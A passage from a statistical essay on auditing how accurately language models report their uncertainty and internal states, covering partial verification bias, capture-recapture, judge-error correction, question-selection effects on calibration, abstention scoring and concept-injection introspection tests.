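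If we assume only that unflagged answers are no more likely to be unstable than flagged ones, the range narrows much less. Up to 90% of the unflagged answers could still be unstable, and the lower limit rises only from 4.5% to 5%.

A base rate from another source can also narrow the range. If a separate study shows that between 8% and 12% of the model's answers to such questions are unstable, the log contains 800 to 1,200 unstable answers, and recall is between 38% and 56%. This estimate becomes less reliable the more the study's questions differ from those in the log.

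#### The break-even share

Auditors can also work backwards from the conclusion that matters to them. Recall falls below 50% when the model has missed more unstable answers than it flagged, which means more than 450, or 4.7% of the unflagged answers. So if the model flags at least half of its unstable answers, no more than about one in 21 of its unflagged answers is unstable.

| Recall falls below | Unstable answers missed | Share of unflagged answers | Random checks needed to rule this out, if all are stable |
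|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 0.5% | about 550 |
| 80% | 112 | 1.2% | about 250 |
| 50% | 450 | 4.7% | about 60 |

The last column uses the usual 95% standard. A company that claims recall above 50% could support the claim with about 60 random checks if they all came out stable. If an audit lacks those checks, readers can at least ask whether the claimed share is believable.

### How much a large biased sample is worth

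*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows why the way a company chooses which cases to check usually matters, even when it has checked thousands.

Let *R* be 1 for each case that someone checked and 0 for the others, and let *G* be 1 for each case in which the state is present and 0 for the others. The difference between the share of checked cases with the state and the true share is the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*, the fraction of cases checked. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). So the error is exactly

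error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being checked and having the state, and σ is the standard deviation of *G*. If the checkers were no more likely to pick cases with the state than cases without it, ρ is close to zero.

A simple random sample with the same squared error would contain about *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1/ρ² cases. Suppose a company checks 10,000 of a million cases and ρ is 0.05. Then *f* is 0.01, and the 10,000 checks give an estimate about as accurate as one from 0.01/0.99 × 400, or about 4, random checks.

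A correlation of 0.05 here means that the checkers strongly favoured cases with the state. If half of the million cases have the state, the checkers picked cases with it about three times as often as cases without it (1.5% compared with 0.5%). About 75% of the checked cases would then have the state, so the estimate would be 25 points too high. Checking more cases improves the estimate only slowly if the correlation stays the same. A hundred thousand checks would give an estimate about as accurate as 44 random checks would, and half a million would be equivalent to about 400.

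Meng applied the formula to a survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, is as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400. The usual margin-of-error formula would give less than a tenth of a percentage point, though the estimate would probably be off by two or three points.

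The 300 checks in the running example do even worse if the auditors pool them, giving a base rate of 34% when the true rate is about 10.2%. That error corresponds to a correlation of 0.14, which makes the 300 checks less useful for estimating the base rate than two random checks. Begg and Greenes' correction removes the part of the correlation that comes from checking flagged answers more often, but not the part that comes from any other preference the checkers had.

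The auditors can't estimate ρ from the checked cases, since *R* is 1 for all of them. They can calculate it once the truth becomes known, as it does after an election. A company could run the full test on one complete batch of answers, work out how far its usual checks were off, and use this as a rough guide to other batches. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the traditional "effective sample size" measures only the precision lost through unequal weights, so it can be large even when the selection is badly biased.

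Meng's formula leaves out every source of error except the choice of people, according to *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a study that used the formula to criticise two very large surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. The reply also argues that a survey that estimates a total poorly can still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding where to send resources. Similarly, a company that checks complaints every month might be able to tell whether its model is getting worse, provided that customers' reasons for complaining stay the same.

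### Counting with two detectors

Auditors can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many states there are in total from two detectors that each miss some. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and tagging some, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch have tags. Epidemiologists apply it to overlapping lists of patients.

Suppose the model's flags identify 450 unstable answers. A probe that reads the model's activations identifies 400, and 180 of these are among the 450. Someone has confirmed every find with the full test. The flags caught 180 of the probe's 400 finds, or 45%. If the probe's finds are typical of all unstable answers, the flags caught 45% of the total, so there are 450 / 0.45 = 1,000 unstable answers:

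total = (finds by A × finds by B) / finds by both = 450 × 400 / 180 = 1,000

This method doesn't need a random sample, and nobody has to test the thousands of answers that neither detector flagged. But the auditors must count only genuine finds. If they left in the 50 false flags, they would calculate a total of 1,111.

The method assumes that answers caught by one detector are no more likely than the rest to be caught by the second. This assumption often fails because some answers are easy for both detectors to catch. Suppose there are 2,000 unstable answers, of which 500 are easy to catch and 1,500 are hard.

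| | Number | Flags catch | Probe catches | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 300 (60%) | 280 (56%) | 168 |
| Hard | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 120 (8%) | 12 |
| Total | 2,000 | 450 | 400 | 180 |

Within each row the detectors work independently, and the totals are the same as before, so the auditors would again estimate 1,000 unstable answers and a recall of 45%. The true recall is 22.5%. The estimate is too high because most of the overlap comes from the easy answers. If the two detectors tended to catch different kinds of answer instead, the estimated total would be too high.

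Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, tested how serious this is by simulating 5,000 patients and three systems for detecting them, in eight scenarios. In some, older patients were easier to find, and in others, one system passed its cases on to another. Each of the five methods they tried was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complicated scenario, the methods that modelled the links between systems came within 20–30% of the true total. They recommend working out how the sources depend on each other before estimating the total.

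A model's reports and a probe probably catch many of the same easy cases, because both depend on the state leaving a clear trace in the activations. Both will miss a state that leaves none. It is therefore usually safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum and the estimated recall as a maximum. A third detector that works differently, such as customer complaints, helps to show how strongly the first two are correlated.

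### Errors in the reference reading

The calculations above treat the full test as always right, but it will sometimes misclassify a stable answer as unstable or the reverse. Many audits also use another AI model as a judge, and its mistakes affect the estimate in the same way.

Suppose a test detects a share *d* of the cases that have the state and gives a false alarm on a share *a* of those that don't. If the true share with the state is θ, the test will report the state in a share *d*θ + *a*(1 − θ) of cases. Solving this for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges:

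true share = (reported share − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

As in the random audit, false alarms mainly distort the count of missed answers. The table assumes that the test detects 95% of unstable answers and that the 300 checks were otherwise a fair sample.

| False-alarm rate | Unstable answers missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 44% |
| 2% | about 410 | 54% |
| 4% | about 210 | 69% |
| 6% | 0 | 100% |

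At a false-alarm rate of 6%, all 12 misses that the checkers found could be mistakes by the test. Auditors need a precise estimate of this rate, which takes many cases. If the test gives four false alarms on 200 answers known to be stable, the rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%, so recall could be almost any value in the table except the one in the last row.

The correction divides by *d* − *a*, so it magnifies every other error when the test is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this difference for AI judges marking exam questions. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, *d* − *a* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3. At 0.09, each percentage point of error in the reported share changes the corrected share by about 11 points.

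Fiedler also found that a test's error rates measured on one model's answers can mislead when applied to another's. On the biology questions, this led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An auditor who compares the recall of two models should therefore measure the test's error rates separately for each. The auditor should also measure them separately for flagged and unflagged answers if the test might treat the two differently, for example because the judge can see the words "I am unsure".

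Checking the two groups with different tests causes a related error. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple physical test for broken elbows. Patients with a positive result were meant to have an X-ray, and those with a negative result a follow-up phone call. The researchers combined the X-ray and phone call results as if they came from the same test. But 181 patients with negative results had X-rays anyway, and those X-rays showed that a negative result was less reliable than the study reported.

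To save money, auditors might ask each flagged question 20 times and each unflagged one only three times. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer would almost always fail a test that requires 18 matches in 20 repeats, but it would match in all three repeats about a third of the time. The three-repeat test would therefore miss many unstable answers that were not flagged, and recall would look too high.

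### Choosing a method

| What the auditors have | Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in both groups, and records of why people chose them | Begg and Greenes' correction, within each subject or other recorded category | Nothing unrecorded affected the choice |
| Checks in both groups, but unclear reasons | The same correction over a range of *k* | The true *k* is within the range |
| Checks on flagged cases only | Worst-case limits and the break-even share | The checked flags are typical of all flags |
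| Checks on flagged cases only, and a base rate from elsewhere | Divide the correct flags by the expected number of cases with the state | The base rate holds for these cases |
| Confirmed finds from two detectors | Capture-recapture | The detectors don't favour the same cases |
| A test that makes mistakes | Rogan and Gladen's correction, before any of the others | The test's error rates are the same wherever the auditors apply them |

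If the auditors can still run new checks, a random sample of unflagged cases is better than any of these. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for software that searches medical records for rare conditions. For software that looks for returning breast cancer among 3,336 patients, the budget was 125 to 175 records from unflagged patients, depending on the outcome.

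The method can also start with a small random sample, then focus the remaining checks where the first ones suggest misses are common. In simulations, this helped when misses were concentrated among patients with high predicted risk, but made little difference when the risk score was a poor guide.

Auditors can still use the checks they were given. In the example, they already know that 12 of the 200 checked unflagged answers are unstable, so they only need to estimate how many of the other 9,300 are unstable, using a new random sample. They should not pool the old and new checks as if both were random.

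Calculation cannot fill some gaps. If the company kept only the flagged answers and did not record how many others there were, auditors cannot work out even the worst-case limits. If nobody has found a missed case, the correction gives a recall of 100% however few cases were checked, and Cronin and Vickers doubt that any correction can overcome a count of zero. If the reference reading fails on the same cases as the model's reports, those reports will look accurate.

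## Choosing questions to test reports of uncertainty

The auditors in the running example started with an existing log of answers. Many evaluations start with someone writing or picking the questions, and that person usually wants difficult ones. Choosing difficult questions can make a model look overconfident even if its reports of uncertainty are accurate.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Tests of calibration should therefore check whether the model's answers are correct, not whether it gives the same answer each time, because a model can be consistently wrong.

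The simplest measure is overconfidence, which is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model says "60%" on 500 questions and gets 350 right, then says "90%" on another 500 and gets 400 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, but it is 10 points off at each level. Expected calibration error (ECE) detects this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps without their signs:

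ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The ECE in this example is 10 points, but chance alone can produce gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to only 20 questions, its measured accuracy will typically be about 8 points away from 70%. With 100 questions, the typical gap is about 4 points.

Neither measure shows whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that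 better calibration alone can't correct a bad ordering. For example, changing every "90%" to "80%" may make the numbers more accurate, but the answers will stay in the same order.

### How a filter makes a calibrated model look overconfident

Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. A test builder who wants a hard test keeps all 300 questions the model missed and only 100 of those it got right. On the new test, the model gets 100 of the 400 questions right, or 25%. It now looks overconfident by 45 percentage points, although the model has not changed.

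The effect of such a filter is easiest to work out in odds:

new odds of being right = old odds × (share of hits kept / share of misses kept)

The old odds of a hit were 7 to 3. The builder kept one hit in seven and every miss, so the new odds are 1 to 3. The same filter would affect other confidence levels as follows.

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy on the filtered test |
|---|---|
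| 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 99% | 93% |

A filter can also make a model look underconfident. If the builder had kept all 700 hits and 100 misses, the model would have been right 87.5% of the time when it reported 70% confidence. Weighting each question by the inverse of its chance of selection would correct for either filter, but only if the builder had recorded those chances.

Test builders often filter questions using an earlier model's answers instead of those of the model they are testing. The distortion then depends on how strongly the two models tend to miss the same questions. Suppose the new model reports 70% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and the earlier model missed half of those 700 and 90% of the other 300. If the builder keeps only the questions the earlier model missed, that leaves 350 the new model gets right and 270 it gets wrong, so its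 accuracy falls to 56%. If the earlier model had missed the same share of both groups, the new model's accuracy would have stayed at 70%.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued about this problem long before language models existed. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100%. Their confidence usually exceeds their accuracy. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they got more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

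Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suggested that people seem overconfident on general-knowledge quizzes largely because of how the questions are chosen. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on clues that usually work. For example, when only one of two large West German cities had a football team in the top league, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who uses this clue on random pairs of cities should be about 91% confident. But quiz writers tend to choose questions where such clues fail. Almost everyone wrongly thinks New York is farther north than Rome, so a quiz is more likely to compare those two cities than Berlin and Rome.

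To test the theory, they listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and made a question from each of the 300 possible pairs. Eighty students said which city in each pair was larger, and also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On the city questions, the students were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident on average. On the general-knowledge questions, they were right 52.9% of the time and 66.7% confident. Neither warning the students about overconfidence nor offering a prize reduced it.

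After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates were about one too low on the general-knowledge questions and about nine too low on the city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues think people judge their totals by past experience of quizzes, which tend to be tricky. The same student could therefore be overconfident about individual answers but accurate about the total.

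In a second experiment with a new random set of cities, 97 students were somewhat overconfident, by 1.8 points on the usual scale and by 3.7 points when they could choose any confidence from 0% to 100%. In 1994, the psychologist Peter Juslin also reported overconfidence close to zero for randomly drawn questions.

The idea behind these experiments came from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a 1944 study in which Brunswik had someone interrupt a woman and ask what was most conspicuous to her at that moment, much as Hurlburt later did with a beeper.

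Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city pairs were easier. Since people are generally overconfident on hard questions, the difference between 72% and 53% accuracy could explain the whole result. They asked people to compare US states by population, voting rate and education level, and found overconfidence. Several groups, including Lyle Brenner and colleagues (1996), then found it on other hard questions. By 1997, the psychologist Gideon Keren thought enough studies had shown overconfidence on carefully randomised questions to settle the matter.

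Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether subject matter caused the difference by picking 50 city pairs that were as difficult as the general-knowledge questions. Students were equally overconfident on both sets, which suggests that it didn't. But this result can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because choosing city pairs that many students had missed also selects on the outcome.

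Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, brought together 95 sets of results from selected questions and 35 from randomly drawn ones. They classed a study as random only if its authors defined a population of things to ask about and said they drew from it at random.

| Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
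| Selected (95 samples) | 64% | 73% | 9 points |
| Randomly drawn (35 samples) | 72% | 73% | 1 point |
| Selected, matched for difficulty (29 samples) | 65% | about 75% | 10 points |
| Randomly drawn, matched for difficulty (12 samples) | 65% | about 70% | 5 points |

People were equally confident about both kinds of question but did worse on the selected ones, as the filtering explanation predicts. When the two kinds were equally difficult, drawing questions at random halved the overconfidence but did not remove it.

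#### Whether the hard-easy effect is real

Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the remaining pattern comes from how psychologists measured it. On a scale from 50% to 100%, people who choose a number slightly carelessly can only err upwards at 50% and downwards at 100%. A group that is right half the time can therefore appear overconfident but never underconfident. Accuracy on Griffin and Tversky's questions about voting and education was close to half, at 51% and 49%.

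Accuracy also appears on both sides of the comparison, since overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose people are truly 75% accurate and 75% confident on each of four sets of questions, but by luck get 80%, 70%, 80% and 70% right. They will look underconfident on the two sets that seem easy and overconfident on the two that seem hard, although all four are equally difficult.

In random samples from Juslin's own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for every one-point rise in accuracy. After corrections for both problems, the fall was 0.20 points, with a margin of error of 0.27. The corrections weaken the case for a real hard-easy effect, but the result is compatible with a fairly large effect as well as with none.

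Question selection seems to explain most of the overconfidence on two-choice general-knowledge questions, but people are also overconfident in other tasks. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about their own and others' behaviour and were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 points.

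### How factual tests for language models choose questions

Several well-known tests of language models use a filter like the one in the example. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. The question writers looked at four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

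The effect on calibration depends on whether the model misses the same questions every time. Suppose GPT-4 is 90% confident on 1,000 questions. If it always gets 900 of them right and always misses the other 100, the rule keeps only those 100, and GPT-4's accuracy on the finished test is zero. If it instead has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, the rule keeps about a third of the questions, and GPT-4 still gets 90% of those right when asked again. Real models are probably somewhere in between.

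Wei and colleagues found that every model they tested overstated its confidence on SimpleQA. Some of this overconfidence could come from the filter, but measuring how much would require the questions that the writers discarded. The Claude models were not used to select the questions, yet the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered only 28.9% correctly. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the questions are hard for models in general. It also suggests that different companies' models miss many of the same questions, in which case the filter distorts Claude's measured calibration too.

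One study measured confidence by asking each question 100 times and recording how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, the best model tested, this frequency roughly matched its accuracy. It might look underconfident on unfiltered questions.

A later test, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that users often ask, which makes the domain more realistic. But its developers kept only questions whose answers they could support from Wikipedia, then used the responses of five open models to select the hardest. These are not the leading commercial models, so the distortion from this selection may be smaller, but it would disappear only if the two groups' errors were unrelated.

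These tests are still useful for comparing how many difficult facts different models know. Developers want questions that leading models get wrong because a test on which every model scores 98% can't rank them. But selecting questions this way makes the tests a poor basis for saying that a model is overconfident in ordinary use.

### Confidence and difficulty in language models

Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without looking at the models' mistakes. Their test, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asks it to guess the person's age at death. The model then states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from official US life tables, so the measured accuracy didn't depend on which people happened to be chosen.

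On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, which allowed 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. An evaluator could therefore make the models look overconfident or underconfident by changing the mix of questions. If about 68% of the questions came from the easiest group and 32% from the hardest, the test would show no overconfidence on average.

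The effect varies greatly between models. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't respond to difficulty. The average was 0.17 for five models that reason at length before answering and 0.73 for six that mostly don't. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it was about as confident on impossible questions as on easy ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap suggests that results for older models are a poor guide to newer ones.

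Other studies use difficulty levels that people assigned in advance. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) tested three models on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. When GPT-4o gave its answer and confidence together, its expected calibration error was 3 points on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right.

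Xu and colleagues then showed models ten questions at a time and asked only how many they could answer correctly, collecting the answers separately. GPT-4o's expected calibration error on expert chemistry fell from 49 to 16 points. As with Gigerenzer's students, asking about a total gave a different result from asking about a single answer, so auditors need to say which kind of question they asked.

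Human difficulty labels don't always match how hard questions are for a model. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better on college physics than on high-school physics. Auditors can still use these labels because they were set before the model answered. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) uses a riskier method, dividing questions into easy and hard according to another measure of the same model's confidence. A question that the model gets wrong with great confidence could therefore count as easy.

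Some models can't report their confidence in a usable form. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) included a prompt in its averages only if at least 80% of the confidence statements were readable. Even for the included prompts, stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, was right only 15.7% of the time, so the gap comes from a small model answering questions it found very hard. The paper also found that overconfidence varied with the task.

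### When a model declines to answer

A model can also express uncertainty by saying "I don't know". Evaluators then need to measure at least coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines a system that answers only when its confidence is at least some threshold τ. Raising τ lowers coverage and, if the confidence is informative, also lowers selective risk.

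Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident on 400 of them and gets 380 right, 70% confident on 300 and gets 210 right, and 30% confident on 300 and gets 90 right. The table shows its results if it answers only above a given confidence. The last two columns show its score with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and −1 or −9 for a wrong answer.

| Answers if confidence is at least | Coverage | Correct answers | Accuracy on attempted questions | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
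|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 680 | 68% | 360 | −2,200 |
| 70% | 70% | 590 | 84% | 480 | −400 |
| 95% | 40% | 380 | 95% | 360 | 200 |

Accuracy on attempted questions rises from 68% to 95% because the model becomes more cautious, while its knowledge is the same in every row. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty *p*, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

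In The FACTS Leaderboard, GPT-5 mini was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted, slightly more than GPT-5.1's 48.7%. But GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and answered only 16.0% of the whole set correctly, while GPT-5.1 declined 11.3% and answered 43.2% correctly. These figures don't show how much GPT-5 mini knows, because its accuracy could have been anywhere from 16.0% to 83.6% if it had answered every question.

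#### Combining the numbers into one score

Wei and colleagues combine accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions into an F-score, their harmonic mean. If a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, its F-score is 2*c*/(*n* + *a*). One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score on SimpleQA was 38.4%, so guessing would raise its expected score on any question it had more than about a 19% chance of getting right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest the penalty score as an alternative. No model in their study would have scored above zero with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer.

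#### Risk–coverage curves

A fair comparison of models uses the same coverage for each. Evaluators can rank each model's answers from most to least confident, calculate the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plot error against coverage. A lower curve is better, and the area under it summarises performance across all levels of coverage. In the example, the error rate would be 5% at 40% coverage, 16% at 70% and 32% at 100%. Changing the model's threshold only moves it along this curve. Learning more facts or ranking its answers more accurately can lower the curve.

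The curve also depends on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using this self-check instead of a simple measure based on the probability of the answer's words reduced the area under the curve from 0.364 to 0.143 on difficult reasoning questions, but only from 0.416 to 0.371 on questions about common misconceptions. For the smaller TinyLlama, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.363 on the misconception questions, so the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

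Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on the reason it should. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, removed a necessary fact from some tax problems and added a contradictory fact to others. The four models that did best on the original problems usually declined when a fact was missing, but declined at most 15% of the time when facts contradicted each other. They instead gave the answer to the original problem in 63–76% of these cases. The same models caught 75–83% of the contradictions when asked separately whether the facts were consistent. A test containing only missing facts would have suggested that these models decline when they should.

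### How to score an undecided case

Leaving undecided cases out of the results can make a tool look much better. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that check whether references in scientific papers are genuine. One tool, which they developed alongside the test, reached a decision on 86% of the references. The table gives its recall (the share of faulty references it caught) and the share of valid references it wrongly flagged.

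| Treatment of undecided references | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Count them as valid | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Count them as faulty | about 99% | about 14% |

Kim and colleagues report the first two rows for this tool. The third row can be calculated from them, since the tool must have left about 17% of the faulty references and 9% of the valid ones undecided. Kim and colleagues use the third rule for systems that pass undecided references to a language model and flag any that remain unresolved.

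How to score undecided cases depends on what happens to them in practice. If a journal lets them through, the tool catches 82% of faulty references. If staff check them all by hand, about 99% of faulty references are either flagged or checked, but staff also have to check about one in seven valid references. A score that leaves out undecided cases describes neither situation unless the evaluator also reports coverage.

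The same choice arises when a model says "I can't tell whether I'm unsure". Michael and colleagues left out 54 answers in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they hadn't planned a way to score them. They also kept only the questions that every model had given a usable answer to, which reduced a set of 230 logic questions to 86. Their reasons were sound, but they excluded some of the clearest reports of uncertainty in the data, and the remaining questions may not be typical of the original set.

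### A procedure for choosing questions

Auditors first define the target population and list its members, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did with cities of more than 100,000 people. The population could be all the questions about prescription drugs that customers asked an assistant in March, with the company's records as the sampling frame.

A computer then draws questions at random from that list. To estimate to within 5 percentage points how often the model is right when it reports 70% confidence, the auditors need about 320 answers given at that confidence. They will probably have to draw several times as many questions, because they can't know in advance how confident the model will be on each.

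After that, nobody should add or remove questions because of how any model answered them. This rules out dropping questions that every model gets right, as well as less obvious filters, such as checking the answer key only when the model disagrees with it. Like rechecking only the answers that a test marked as unstable, this selective checking corrects errors in one direction only, so the model's accuracy will look too high. Staff should check a random selection of all the questions, as Wei and colleagues did when a third person answered 1,000 of theirs. That check suggested that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems such as ambiguous wording or more than one correct answer, so even a model that is always right would sometimes appear to be wrong.

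If the auditors want more hard questions, they should define difficulty by something they know before the model answers, such as how rarely a drug is prescribed or how many steps a calculation takes. They can then draw more questions from the hard group and weight the results to match the mix of questions in the domain. Sorting questions by how many models missed them would repeat the problem with Juslin's four sets, where bad luck alone makes a set look hard and the people answering it look overconfident.

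The auditors should also decide beforehand how to score refusals, hedged answers and confidence statements they can't read. The report should then give, for the whole domain and for each difficulty group:

- coverage, and accuracy on both attempted questions and all questions
- average confidence, and accuracy at each confidence level with the number of answers behind it
- the error rate at several levels of coverage, if the model gives a confidence for every answer

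If auditors have only a filtered test, they can report how the model did on that test and compare its risk–coverage curve with those of other models on the same questions. They can't use the test to say how often the model's answers to customers are right when it reports 70% confidence.

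## Testing reports with states planted by the experimenter

Auditors who check an existing log spend most of their effort looking for states the model did not mention. If experimenters plant a state, they know it is there, so they can count every trial in which the model doesn't mention it as a miss. Trials with nothing planted give the false-positive rate.

We can fill in a whole table from the results of Lindsey's test of Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 randomly chosen words, if we take "about 20%" to mean 10 words.

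| | Concept planted | Nothing planted |
|---|---|---|
| Model reported it and named it | about 10 | 0 |
| Model did not | about 40 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 100 |

Recall is 20% and there are no false positives. But the experimenter chose both totals, so the table does not show how often such states occur in ordinary use. The 50 planted trials are also a sample, and how far the 20% generalises depends on which concepts were planted, where and how strongly, how the question was worded and which replies counted.

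### Planting a concept step by step

Most researchers who use concept injection follow roughly Lindsey's procedure:

1. They ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before its reply begins.
2. They do the same with many other words and subtract the average. What remains is the pattern for bread: *v* = *a*(bread) − average *a*(other words).
3. They tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. Then they ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
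4. As the model processes the question and writes its answer, they add the pattern to its activations *h* at that layer: *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength.
5. They repeat the question with nothing added.
6. A second model reads the replies and scores them.

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, reported detecting an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because the planted pattern also makes the model more likely to say the word for the concept. In one trial, Opus 4.1 began by denying that it had detected anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. It could have inferred this from the word it had already written, as any reader could.

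### Choosing concepts, layers and strengths

Lindsey chose the words at random, so the 20% is a fair estimate for words of that kind, though with only 50 words the true rate could be from about 11% to 33%. The rate also depends on the mix of words. In a separate test with 50 concepts from each of several categories, Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it recognised some concepts in every category.

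Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, show how much the choice of concepts can affect the detection rate. They planted 500 concepts in Gemma-3-27B, an open model, and split them by how often the model noticed them. The 242 concepts above their cut-off had an average detection rate of 66.1%, and the other 258 averaged 8.8%. The average for all 500 is about 37%, so a researcher who had dropped the harder concepts would have reported a rate almost twice as high.

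Zou and colleagues also used a screened pool of 300 concepts, so the 66% of planted trials on which Gemma-3-12B named the right position is not an estimate for concepts in general.

Repeating a trial with the same concept adds less information than trying a new one. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) planted 150 concepts in Gemma-3-27B, a model that takes images as well as text, and collected five replies for each. The model detected and named the concept in 32.1% of the 750 replies, with a 95% range of 26.0% to 39.2%, about twice as wide as it would be for 750 independent replies. The model identified 70 of the 150 concepts at least once.

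#### Where to plant the concept

Lederman and Mahowald planted 821 concepts (Lindsey's 50 and 771 other common nouns) in two very large open models. They tested 15 layers of Qwen3-235B and eight of Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers.

| | Model reports an injection | Model also names the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
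| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Both models reported injections most often at layer 30, but Qwen named the concept most often at layer 70. The best layer therefore depends on whether researchers count reporting an injection or naming the concept as success.

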